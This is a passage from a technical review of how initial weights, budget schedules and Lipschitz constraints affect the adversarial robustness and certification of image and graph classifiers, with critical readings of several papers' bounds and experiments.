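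The bound falls as the network gets wider, and faster when the initial weights are smaller. The proof bounds the gradient by adding up, over all hidden units, the size of the output weight times the length of the hidden weight vector. But the same sum also bounds the output, so when it is close to zero, the network outputs almost nothing and can't have learned its labels.

The experiments are more informative because they measure networks after 50 epochs. Two-layer networks that started with very small weights had much lower perturbation stability than lazily trained ones, and their stability kept falling as width increased. Small initial weights need not reduce clean accuracy much. A 110-layer residual network reached 92.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from such a start and 92.9% with He initialisation. But Zhu and colleagues didn't attack these networks, so the comparison doesn't cover robust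 accuracy.

When they made the initial weights even smaller, the improvement was less than they had expected, and they suggest that the bound is too loose. Part of the mismatch comes from how they simplify the bound. They state that it falls as $m^{-2.5}$ for $c=2$ and as $m^{-4.5}$ for $c=3$, but this keeps only the second term in the brackets. When $m$ is much larger than $n^2$, the first term is larger, and the bound falls as $m^{-1.5}$ and $m^{-2.5}$. At a width of 10,000, the predicted difference between the two initializations is then a factor of ten thousand instead of a hundred million.

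### A bound from the initial norm

Ennadir and colleagues work mainly with graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN) mixes the features of neighbouring nodes, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function. An attacker can change node features or add and remove edges. The adversarial risk $\mathcal R_\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the output that an attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ can cause, averaged over the data.

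The proof first bounds the risk in terms of the final weights. If the nonlinear functions never increase distances, a perturbation of size ε changes the output of an ordinary network by at most ε times the product of the layers' norms. For a GCN whose node features are attacked, the bound has an extra factor that depends on the paths through the graph.

It then bounds the final norms by the initial ones. Let $W_t$ be a layer's weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, and let $W_*$ be the local optimum that training approaches. Assume that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in weight space, where $L$ now stands for the smoothness of the loss and not for depth. The gradient is zero at $W_*$, so at $W_{t-1}$ its length is at most $L\|W_{t-1}-W_*\|$. Therefore

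$$\|W_t\|\;\le\;(1+\eta L)\,\|W_{t-1}\|+\eta L\,\|W_*\| .$$

With $\eta\le1/L$, each step at most doubles the initial weights' contribution. Repeating this $t$ times for each of $T$ layers gives, for an ordinary network,

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon\;\le\;\varepsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big).$$

For Gaussian initial weights with mean μ and covariance Σ, Ennadir and colleagues replace $\|W_0\|$ with $\sqrt{\mu^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$, so a larger mean or variance raises the bound. When the attacker changes edges, the product of norms appears twice in the bound because the altered graph enters every layer, and they conclude that initialisation matters more for such attacks. They recommend keeping the initial weights small and limiting the number of epochs, but only as far as clean accuracy allows, since a network whose weights start at zero learns badly.

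### What the bound can and cannot predict

The bound is far too large to be informative about a real network. After 200 epochs, $2^t$ is about $10^{60}$. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs for 300 epochs, which makes the product of the two factors about $10^{180}$.

They note that $(1+\eta L)^t$ is a sharper factor than $2^t$, and that for a small learning rate it is close to $1+\eta Lt$, which grows only linearly. This linear approximation holds only while $\eta Lt$ is well below 1. With $\eta L=0.01$, the factor is 7.3 after 200 epochs, while the approximation gives 3. After 300 epochs, the factor is 19.8 and the approximation gives 4.

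This growth comes from the proof, which lets every step push the weights outwards as far as the inequality permits. If training converges to $W_*$, as the proof assumes, the norm of the weights settles at $\|W_*\|$ while the bound keeps rising. The same assumptions give a much tighter limit. When $\eta\le1/L$, a step that moves the weights by a distance $s$ lowers the loss by at least $s^2/(2\eta)$. The loss can't fall below zero, so after $t$ steps the weights are at most $\sqrt{2\eta t\,\ell_0}$ from their start, where $\ell_0$ is the initial loss. A network guessing among seven classes has a loss of about 1.95, so with the experiments' learning rate of 0.01 and 300 epochs, the weights can move by at most about 3.4.

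A tighter bound on the norm would still not settle which initialisation is better. $\|W_*\|$ is fixed in the formula, but when a network has many solutions, the initial weights help determine which one training reaches. In standard training of Feng and Paudice's two-weight model, for example, the final weights depend entirely on the initial ones. Changing $\|W_0\|$ while holding $\|W_*\|$ constant leaves out this effect. A lower upper bound also does not prove greater robustness, since the bound can fall from 100 to 10 while the quantity it bounds rises from 1 to 5. In addition, the risk is an absolute change in output, so multiplying the last layer by ten makes the risk ten times as large without changing any prediction.

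Ennadir and colleagues prove another version for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a fixed rate or faster in every direction. For these losses, the influence of the initial weights shrinks with every epoch, so longer training lowers the bound instead of raising it. But a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, while the loss of a network with a hidden layer generally has several, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights gives a different point with the same loss.

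### The experiments on graphs and digits

The experimental results are more useful than the bound. Each number is an average over ten runs, without error bars. Of the attacks in the table, PGD on graphs changes edges by following the gradient, Mettack chooses its changes by differentiating through training, and DICE adds and removes edges.

| Data | Network | Attack | Initialisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
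| Cora and CiteSeer (citation networks) | GCN | PGD and Mettack, 10–40% of edges | Gaussian, increasing variance | Attacks succeed more often, with gaps of 5–15% at some of the larger budgets |
| Cora and CiteSeer | GCN | PGD and Mettack | Uniform or orthogonal, increasing scale | Attacks succeed more often |
| Cora | Graph isomorphism network | PGD | Uniform, orthogonal, He, Xavier | Similar clean accuracy, with gaps that grow with the budget |
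| MNIST | Ordinary deep network | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Uniform, orthogonal, He, Xavier | A gap of about 60% between best and worst |
| Cora, CiteSeer and ACM | GCNs with built-in defences | PGD, Mettack and DICE | Several schemes | A small gap on Cora and clear gaps on the other two |

The abstract claims gaps of up to 50%, which is lower than the MNIST figure in the paper's text. Either would be a large effect for a choice that requires no extra work. But both figures compare the best scheme tested with the worst, so they overstate what someone who already uses a standard scheme could gain.

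The Gaussian experiments are also better evidence about oversized weights than about ordinary ones. In the DICE tests, the standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the He rule would set it to 0.037 for the first layer on Cora, which has 1,433 features per node. The results show that starting far above the usual scale is harmful, but not that starting below it helps.

In the tests on training length, clean accuracy rose and levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. The decline is in the direction the bound suggests, but ordinary overfitting could produce the same curve. Wang and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect over a shorter period of standard training. They stopped training once any hidden unit's weights had moved a set distance from their initial values, and varied that distance. All the networks had a clean test error below 1%, but those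 whose weights had moved further seemed to resist a one-step attack better.

Melamed and colleagues studied the weights that standard training leaves at their initial values. These weights could explain much of the effect of initial scale. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image, and PGD can brighten them. On a graph, a new edge can bring in features that played little part in training. In both cases, the initial scale matters most for inputs that only an attacker would produce.

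If this explanation is right, adversarial training should shrink the gaps, because it changes those weights too. None of the experiments tests this. The defences in the table are a network that represents nodes by Gaussian distributions and a filter that removes edges between dissimilar nodes. Hua et al. (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, combine a chosen initialization with adversarial training, but they start from pretrained weights and do not vary the scale of random initial weights.

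### Priority and later work

Ennadir and colleagues describe their paper as the first theoretical study, to their knowledge, of how initialisation affects robustness. That may be true for graph neural networks, but three earlier papers, none of which they cite, had studied ordinary networks. Zhu and colleagues had compared three initialisation schemes two years earlier, and Dohmatob and Bietti had followed sensitivity from initialisation to the end of training. Melamed and colleagues had proved in 2023 that smaller initial weights reduce sensitivity in directions in which the data do not vary. Their result, like Ennadir and colleagues', concerns the worst perturbation. Ennadir and colleagues' bound also includes the number of epochs, but that is its least reliable part.

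Two papers from 2025 suggest that the size of the initial weights is sometimes the wrong quantity to look at. One of them, *One-Time Soft Alignment Enables*, looks instead at how two sets of weights relate to each other. It concerns learning rules that send errors backwards through a separate set of weights, whereas backpropagation reuses the forward ones. It reports that aligning the two sets once, before training, leads to flatter minima and better robustness, and that a moderate mismatch between them can make a network more robust than standard backpropagation does.

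In *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) study networks built so that the output can never change by more than the input does. They find that in two standard designs, the variance of the initial weights does not affect the variance of the output, which depends only on the dimensions of the weight matrices. They also show that the signal at initialisation always decays to zero in deep networks of this kind. Such an untrained network would score almost perfectly on perturbation stability, even though it gives nearly the same output for every input.

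## When does adversarial training fail because of where it starts?

In adversarial training, a network sometimes never starts to learn. Mądry and colleagues attributed this failure in their smallest MNIST networks to a lack of capacity. Training can also fail when a robust solution exists but cannot be reached from the initial weights. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) derives how adversarial training changes the variance of random initial weights, and when this change stops a deep network from learning.

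### The slope of a random network

Mean field theory describes a wide random network by a few averages instead of its individual weights. Each unit sums so many independent terms that its input is nearly Gaussian, so we only need to track the variance from layer to layer, much as He and colleagues did. But an attacker chooses a perturbation using the whole network, and the variances of the layers are of little use for predicting that choice. Kumano and colleagues address this by using the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks. Around any input $x$, the network computes $J(x)\,x+a(x)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian.

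Their network has $L$ layers of width $N$, and its weights start with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Two further random matrices, which training leaves alone, connect these layers to the $d$ inputs and $K$ outputs. As $N$ grows, each entry of the Jacobian becomes an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\omega^L/d$, where

$$\omega=\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\ \text{ (plain network)},\qquad \omega=1+\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\ \text{ (residual network)}.$$

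In a plain network (one without residual connections), He initialisation sets $\sigma_w^2=2$, which makes $\omega=1$, so the slope does not depend on depth. The same weights give $\omega=2$ in a residual network, and the variance of the slope grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. Kumano and colleagues therefore start their residual networks with $\sigma_w^2$ at 0.1 or 0.01. Their theory needs no assumptions about the data because the distribution of the Jacobian is the same at every input.

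### From slope to shrinking weights

The adversarial loss in this theory is the largest change in the output that a perturbation can cause, and training minimises its sum with the ordinary classification loss. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the effects of all $d$ inputs add up. Each entry of the Jacobian has an average size of $\sqrt{2\omega^L/(\pi d)}$, so the output changes by at most about

$$\varepsilon\,\beta\,\omega^{L/2},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{2d/\pi}.$$

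For MNIST, β is 22.3. In a plain network with He initialisation, an attack with a budget of 0.1 can therefore change an output by about 2.2, although the outputs are typically no larger than about 1. For an ℓ2 attack, with the change measured at the output that changes most, β is 1 whatever the size of the image. The bound was close to the measured loss in untrained three-layer networks 40,000 units wide. A few measurements were slightly above it, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to the finite width.

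They then use the bound in place of the loss. In a plain network, $\omega$ is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the gradient of the bound with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight. Training on it shrinks all the weights at the same relative rate, as weight decay does. Kumano and colleagues assume that the classification loss has no average effect on the variance early in training. Starting from He initialisation, they get

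$$\sigma_w^2(t)=(1-ct)\,\sigma_w^2(0),\qquad c=\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{2N},$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps times the learning rate. The variance falls faster with a larger budget and more slowly in a wider network. The formula seems to be missing a factor of 2, because the square of a weight shrinks at twice the relative rate of the weight itself. Correcting this would halve all the times below but leave the comparisons between networks unchanged.

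On MNIST, with ten layers and a budget of 0.3, the variance followed the predicted line over 2,000 steps. It fell by about 0.1% or less in that time, so the experiment confirms only the start of the decline.

### Why a plain network can stop learning

During training, the gradient passes backwards through the layers, and each layer of a plain network multiplies its squared length by $\omega$. After $L$ layers the factor is $\omega^L$. If training needs this factor to stay above some small number $m$, then $\omega$ must stay above $m^{1/L}$. He initialisation starts at exactly 1, and adversarial training pushes $\omega$ down towards the threshold. According to the linear formula, it gets there at time

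$$T=\big(1-m^{1/L}\big)\,\frac{2N}{\varepsilon\beta}.$$

Kumano and colleagues use $m=0.0001$, which gives:

| Depth | Lowest workable $\omega$ | Tolerable loss of variance | Width needed for the same $T$, relative to depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 60% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 21% | 2.9 |

The time available doubles if the width doubles and halves if the budget doubles. Standard training does not reduce the variance in this way, and Kumano and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained plain networks with 10,000 layers from a suitable initialisation.

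The linear formula is only accurate for small changes, though, and a loss of 37% is not small. As the weights shrink, the bound flattens and the shrinkage slows down. The differential equation behind the formula is

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=-c\,\omega^{L/2}.$$

Solving it for a 20-layer network gives a time of $6.9/c$ to reach the threshold, about 19 times as long as the $0.37/c$ from the linear formula. For ten layers, the time is $9.7/c$ instead of $0.60/c$. The time is still proportional to width and inversely proportional to the budget, but plain networks should take much longer to reach the threshold than the published formula implies.

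The same equation shows that larger initial weights would hardly help. Suppose a 20-layer network starts at $\omega=1.58$. During backpropagation, the gradient's squared length then grows 10,000-fold, and the gradient itself about 100-fold. This makes the adversarial loss so steep that $\omega$ falls to 1 within a time of $0.11/c$, which adds less than 2% to the time available. Much smaller initial weights do not work either, because the signal would vanish along with the adversarial loss.

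In a residual network, $\omega$ is $1+\sigma_w^2/2$, which is never below 1, so shrinking weights cannot make the gradient vanish. The gradient can still explode if the weights start too large, but adversarial training reduces that risk over time. Kumano and colleagues prove that adversarial training can bring such a network into the trainable range even if its initial weights were not chosen carefully. In this theory, residual connections therefore matter more than the scale of the initial weights.

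### The test on MNIST

Kumano and colleagues trained networks of many depths and widths on MNIST. In adversarial training, a plain 20-layer network 256 units wide could not fit the training data, but one 512 units wide could. In standard training, every combination of depth and width reached high accuracy, so the failures came from the adversarial loss.

The numerical match is less certain. The main text gives the budget as 0.3 and the appendix as 0.1. Kumano and colleagues cannot predict the value of $T$ that separates success from failure, and chose 160 because it matched the results. With that value and 20 layers, the linear formula gives a critical width of about 480 for a budget of 0.1, which falls between the widths of the two networks, but about 1,450 for a budget of 0.3. These runs also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so $T=160$ does not correspond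 to any particular number of training steps.

Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that the theory applies only early in training and that most of its results need a width of about 1,000 or more, whereas the network that failed had a quarter of that width. They also note in an appendix that the condition on gradients strictly holds only for the classification loss. They still consider the condition necessary, because a network that receives no gradient from the classification loss cannot learn to classify.

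### Does adversarial training use up capacity?

The theory also predicts that adversarial training reduces a network's capacity, which Kumano and colleagues measure with the Fisher–Rao norm. For a network with weights $w$ and outputs $f_i$, it is $\sum_i(w\cdot\nabla_w f_i)^2$. It measures how strongly the outputs respond when all the weights grow in proportion. For a plain network with He initialisation and no biases, its average is

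$$LK\,(1-cLt),$$

or, leaving out constants, $L-tL^2/N$. Doubling the depth doubles the initial capacity but makes it fall four times as fast. If a ten-layer network has gone from 10 units to 9, a 20-layer network of the same width has gone from 20 to 16. The deeper network has lost more but still has more left. Kumano and colleagues recommend increasing the width along with the depth so that $L^2/N$ stays constant.

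This norm probably does not measure capacity in the sense that matters here. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so $w\cdot\nabla_w f_i=Lf_i$, and the norm is exactly $L^2$ times the squared length of the output. (Kumano and colleagues get $L$ instead of $L^2$ because they assume that certain cross terms average to zero, which they admit does not always hold.) A falling norm therefore means that the outputs are getting smaller, which does not imply that the network can represent fewer functions.

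Their experiments with fully trained networks do show that width matters. They trained residual networks on MNIST for 200 epochs and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.1:

| Width | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 13.1% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

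A network with five layers of width 250 has as many trainable weights as one with 20 layers of width 125, but the first reached 45.8% robust accuracy and the second only 8.7%. The number of parameters, which is the quantity in Bubeck and Sellke's law, cannot explain that difference. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, though accuracy was lower.

These networks are weak, however. Mądry and colleagues' convolutional network reached 89.3% on MNIST with three times the budget. Kumano and colleagues also discuss *Do wider neural networks really help adversarial robustness?* (2021), in which extra width did not necessarily make residual networks more robust on CIFAR-10. They suggest that width preserves capacity but makes a network less stable under perturbation, and that which effect is larger depends on the data and the architecture.

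### How a large budget holds a network at its start

Mean field theory follows the size of the weights. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, look instead at the shape of the loss around the initial weights. They illustrate it with a model that has a single weight θ and a single input of 1, with the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta})$. The loss falls as θ becomes more negative. If an attacker can change the input by ε, the adversarial loss is

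$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

A small move from $\theta = 0$ in the right direction lowers this loss at a rate of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, which is 0.5 without an attack and 0.2 with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.6$. With a budget of 1.2, the loss rises whichever way $\theta$ moves, so the best weight is zero and the model ignores its input.

The same thing happens to any linear classifier without biases once the attacker can set the input to all zeros. All classes then get the same score, and no weights can do better than zero weights. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of classes. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but common initialisations start their weights close to zero.

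Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 updates of training on CIFAR-10. With a larger budget, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved away from their initial values more slowly, and the training error took longer to fall.

At the end of training, by contrast, larger perturbation budgets left larger gradients, and the weights kept bouncing around. This happens because the adversarial loss has kinks where perturbations tie for the highest loss, and a larger budget can make these kinks sharper. In the one-weight example, the slope jumps by ε as θ crosses zero.

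Liu and colleagues also found that the loss curved more sharply around the final weights when the budget was larger. Feng and Paudice tracked curvature over the course of adversarial training and saw it fall, but they didn't compare budgets. They also held the adversarial examples fixed when they measured curvature, which leaves out the effect of switching perturbations.

Training with a large perturbation budget can also make a whole layer output zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training input, called a dead unit, still outputs zero when the perturbations are small enough, so adversarial training tends to favour such units. If all the units in a layer of a plain network die, no gradient reaches the layers below, and the layers above receive the same signal for every image. The network then predicts the same class for every image and cannot recover. According to Liu and colleagues,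 this usually happens in narrow networks trained with large budgets.

Dead layers could also account for Kumano and colleagues' result on MNIST. A deep, narrow network has many layers that could die, and a residual connection carries the signal past a dead layer. Measuring the variance and counting the dead units in the failed networks would show which explanation is right.

The starting point may also matter more when the budget is large. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different initial weights, then searched for a low-loss path between the two trained networks. Such paths were easy to find after standard training or adversarial training with a small budget. With larger budgets, even the best paths they found crossed regions of higher loss.

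### Raising the budget gradually

If a large budget keeps the network near its initial weights, training can start with a smaller budget. Liu and colleagues raise the budget from zero to its target, either linearly or along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10 they also tried repeating the schedule three times and combining the predictions of the networks saved at the end of each repetition. The table compares a constant budget with the linear schedule and gives the lowest robust accuracy among five attacks.

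| Data and network | Budget | Constant: clean | Constant: robust | Linear: clean | Linear: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.4 | 98.4% | 80.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG (a plain network) | 8/255 | 71.8% | 41.4% | 76.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual network | 8/255 | 81.4% | 42.7% | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| VGG, three networks combined | 8/255 | 71.7% | 43.4% | 78.1% | 44.4% |
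| Residual, three networks combined | 8/255 | 79.0% | 49.0% | 79.7% | 49.3% |

The budget schedule raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. For the residual network, repeating the learning-rate schedule and combining three networks added 6 points even with a constant budget. Liu and colleagues report that their schedules always beat a constant budget, but the cosine schedule did worse on VGG under one of the strongest attacks, though by less than the variation between runs.

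The schedule made a bigger difference in narrow networks. Liu and colleagues reduced the MNIST network to a quarter and then an eighth of its usual width. With a constant budget of 0.4, training failed to converge, but with either schedule these networks did nearly as well as larger ones. The narrow networks could therefore represent a fairly robust solution that training at the full budget did not find. A lack of capacity may be only part of the reason Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed.

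Gradually raising the learning rate instead of the budget did not work as well. The lowest of three final learning rates gave a worse result than raising the budget, and at the higher two, some runs did well but others failed to converge.

### Starting from weights that are already robust

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, change the initial weights instead of the schedule. When they trained a convolutional network on MNIST from random weights, the adversarial loss on the training set did not fall for budgets above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the random initialisation made little difference. But when they took a network trained with a budget of 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs with a budget of 0.4, the loss fell quickly. A 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 behaved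 the same way when the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255 or 32/255.

| Data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the test budget in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 only | 98% | 91% (0.3), 15% (0.4) |
| MNIST | 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% (0.3), 90% (0.4) |
| MNIST | Raised from 0 to 0.4 by 0.01 per epoch | 98% | 95% (0.3), 91% (0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 only | 87% | 53% (8/255), 18% (16/255), 1% (32/255) |
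| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% (8/255), 32% (16/255), 10% (32/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% (8/255), 24% (16/255), 16% (32/255) |

The networks trained only with the smaller budget are a weak baseline, since nobody would expect them to withstand perturbations larger than those they trained on. The failure from random weights at the same large budget is a better comparison, but that failure is not general. Liu and colleagues trained an MNIST network from random weights at a constant budget of 0.4 and reached 80.4% robust accuracy. They used a different network and a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of Shaeiri and colleagues' usual rate. The limit of 0.35 therefore seems specific to Shaeiri and colleagues' setup, even though they tried several variations.

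Starting from the weights of a network trained on clean images did not help, so learning what digits generally look like is not enough. The benefit must come from something that adversarial training adds to the weights.

Shaeiri and colleagues also raised the budget to 0.5, where robust accuracy on MNIST appeared to be 80%. This cannot be real robustness, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image a uniform grey. A PGD attack with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations cut the accuracy to 30%, and one that followed the gradient instead of its sign cut it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to resist the weaker attack used in training, much like the FGSM-trained networks that failed against PGD. The same stronger attacks hardly lowered the accuracy of the network trained with a budget of 0.4.

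Shaeiri and colleagues measured the adversarial loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final weights. When training started from random weights, the loss curved smoothly upwards along this line at small budgets but became irregular at large ones. When training started from weights already robust to a smaller budget, the loss stayed close to convex even at the larger budget, and the loss at the smaller budget stayed low along the whole line. This suggests that training moves through weights that remain robust to the smaller budget. But gradient descent does not follow a straight line, so a bump along the line does not prove that training from random weights cannot reach robust ones.

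### Does the theory explain why these remedies work?

Mean field theory explains part of the benefit of a gradual schedule. The weights shrink at a rate proportional to the budget, so a small budget at the start leaves the gradients intact for longer. But Liu and colleagues' linear schedule reaches its target halfway through training, so the accumulated budget is only a quarter less than if training had used the full budget from the start. After the halfway point, the weights should shrink as fast as they would without the schedule, unless the network has by then learned so much that the theory no longer applies.

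For robust starting weights, the theory predicts the opposite of what happened. A network trained with a budget of 0.3 should already have lost some of its variance and so be closer to the threshold than a fresh random draw. Weights from standard training should have kept their variance and made a better start, but they did not help. Trained weights are not independent Gaussians, so these results do not refute the theorems, but they show that variance alone cannot explain what makes a start good. Vanishing gradients also do not explain why Shaeiri and colleagues' residual network failed at large budgets, since residual networks have no lower threshold.

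Liu and colleagues' analysis of linear models explains why training starts slowly when the budget is large, but it cannot explain why a different starting point leads to a better solution. The adversarial loss of a linear model is convex, so it has no poor local minima.

On MNIST, the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in robust networks may explain why it helps to start from a network trained with a smaller budget. Suppose a filter subtracts 0.3 from a pixel and sets negative results to zero. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4, of which 0.1 gets through, and lower a white pixel to 0.6, of which 0.3 gets through. White still gives three times the signal of black, compared with only 1.5 times without the threshold. If a network has already been trained with a budget of 0.3, training it for 0.4 would therefore only have to raise the thresholds a little.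 Standard training does not push a network toward such thresholds, which would explain why starting from its weights does not help.

This explanation would also fit the results on CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to black or white and a threshold removes much of the image along with the attack. Shaeiri and colleagues tried several gradual schedules there, and none achieved good robust accuracy without overfitting. Nobody has tested the idea directly, for example by starting a network with thresholds built in and then training it at 0.4. Shaeiri and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work.

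## What can constraints kept on the weights throughout training guarantee?

A limit on the weights that holds after every update also holds for the final network. If the limit bounds how much the network can amplify a change in its input, it provides a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance changes a prediction.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose that a network's logits have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of $K$, so a perturbation δ moves the vector of logits by at most $K\|\delta\|_2$. Let $M$ be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close this gap. The shortest way is to lower the highest logit by $M/2$ and raise the other by $M/2$, which moves the vector by $\sqrt{M^2/4+M^2/4}=M/\sqrt2$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

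$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

With $M=0.8$ and $K=1$, the certified radius is about 0.57. With $K=10$ it would be 0.057.

A small $K$ doesn't help if the gaps between logits are small too. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) therefore builds the condition into the loss, which pushes the correct logit to exceed every other by at least $\sqrt2\,cK$, where $c$ is the desired radius. Penalising the layers' norms does nothing to enlarge the gaps, which may be why Roth and colleagues gained little from it in an ordinary network.

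*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing a certificate takes only one run of the network, but that the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least as large as the attack budget. No attack within the budget can reduce accuracy below this figure, whereas accuracy measured under a particular attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. An adversarially trained network may be just as robust, but proving it is hard because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

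### Why ordinary networks give useless certificates

After ordinary training, a network's exact Lipschitz constant is unknown. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms (their largest singular values).

This product is far too large even before training. In a wide square matrix with independent random entries of standard deviation $s$, the largest singular value is close to $2s\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width. He initialisation sets $s=\sqrt{2/m}$, so each layer has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. Ten layers give $(2\sqrt2)^{10}=32{,}768$. With this $K$, a gap of 0.8 certifies a radius of 0.000017, which is less than 1/200 of one brightness step of a single pixel in an 8-bit image.

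Yet a typical signal keeps its size through all ten layers, because the ReLU cancels each matrix's average stretch of about $\sqrt2$. The product leaves out the ReLU's shrinking, which overstates the typical gain by $\sqrt2$ per layer, or 32 over ten layers. It also treats every layer as receiving the vector it stretches most, which adds another factor of 2 per layer, or 1,024 over ten layers. The true Lipschitz constant lies somewhere between the typical gain and the product. Bounds such as Kumano and colleagues' are much tighter for random networks, but they require random weights, so they can't certify a trained network.

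### Keeping every layer at 1

If no layer can stretch a vector, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is at most 1, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. One way to ensure this is to estimate each weight matrix's largest singular value with the power method and divide the matrix by it. But this limits only the largest singular value. If most of the others are near 0.5, a typical signal shrinks by about half in every layer, and after ten layers it has about a thousandth of its original length. The bound of 1 still holds, but the gaps between logits are tiny.

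Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept the weight matrices approximately orthogonal throughout training. They report that their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary networks.

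*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) initializes each weight matrix as orthogonal and keeps it orthogonal throughout training. Ordinary gradient descent adds a small matrix to the weights, which would break the constraint. *LipNeXt* instead multiplies the weights by a small rotation computed from the gradient, which preserves the constraint because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. To save time, it computes each rotation approximately, and once per epoch it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

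The activation function can also keep a network from reaching the slope its constraints allow. The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but each of its two layers then has a norm of $\sqrt2$. If both layers are rescaled to norm 1, the network computes only $|x|/2$. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) replaces the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves their norm. If the first layer outputs $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and a second layer with weights $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ produces exactly $|x|$.

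### Starting weights that make the signal fade

In some 1-Lipschitz designs, the weights start as ordinary random numbers and a rescaling step enforces the limit. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) take the dot product of each column of the weight matrix with every column, including itself, add up the absolute values, and divide the column by the square root of the sum. Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies this divisor by ten, so the rescaled weights don't change. This is why Juston and colleagues found that the initial variance has no effect.

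The divisor is too large for random weights. Random columns are nearly perpendicular, but each overlaps slightly with all the others, and adding absolute values treats these small overlaps as if they all reinforced one another. Juston and colleagues prove that the variance of the signal at least halves in every layer of a plain ReLU network. In wide layers it falls much faster. For square layers of width $m$, their formula implies that each layer multiplies the variance by roughly

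$$\frac{1}{2\big(1+\sqrt{2m/\pi}\big)},$$

which is about 1/74 for a width of 2,048.

Random biases can keep the output's variance near 1, but in a deep network the output then depends mostly on the biases and hardly on the image. The gradients still vanish, because the biases do not enter the calculation that passes gradients backwards. Juston and colleagues do not solve this problem or cover residual networks.

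Starting from orthogonal weights would remove most of the decay. The columns of an orthogonal matrix do not overlap, so the rescaling leaves them unchanged and only the ReLU's halving remains. Hu and colleagues note that trained AOL layers end up nearly orthogonal. Random initialization therefore starts these networks far from the kind of weights they eventually reach.

### Starting weights that make interval bounds explode

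For ℓ∞ attacks, researchers often use interval bound propagation (IBP), which puts no fixed limit on the weights. IBP gives each pixel an interval of width $2\varepsilon$ and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's value. If the correct logit stays highest even in the worst combination of the final intervals, the prediction is certified. Certified training uses these intervals to compute an upper bound on the adversarial loss and minimises that bound, whereas PGD training minimises a lower bound.

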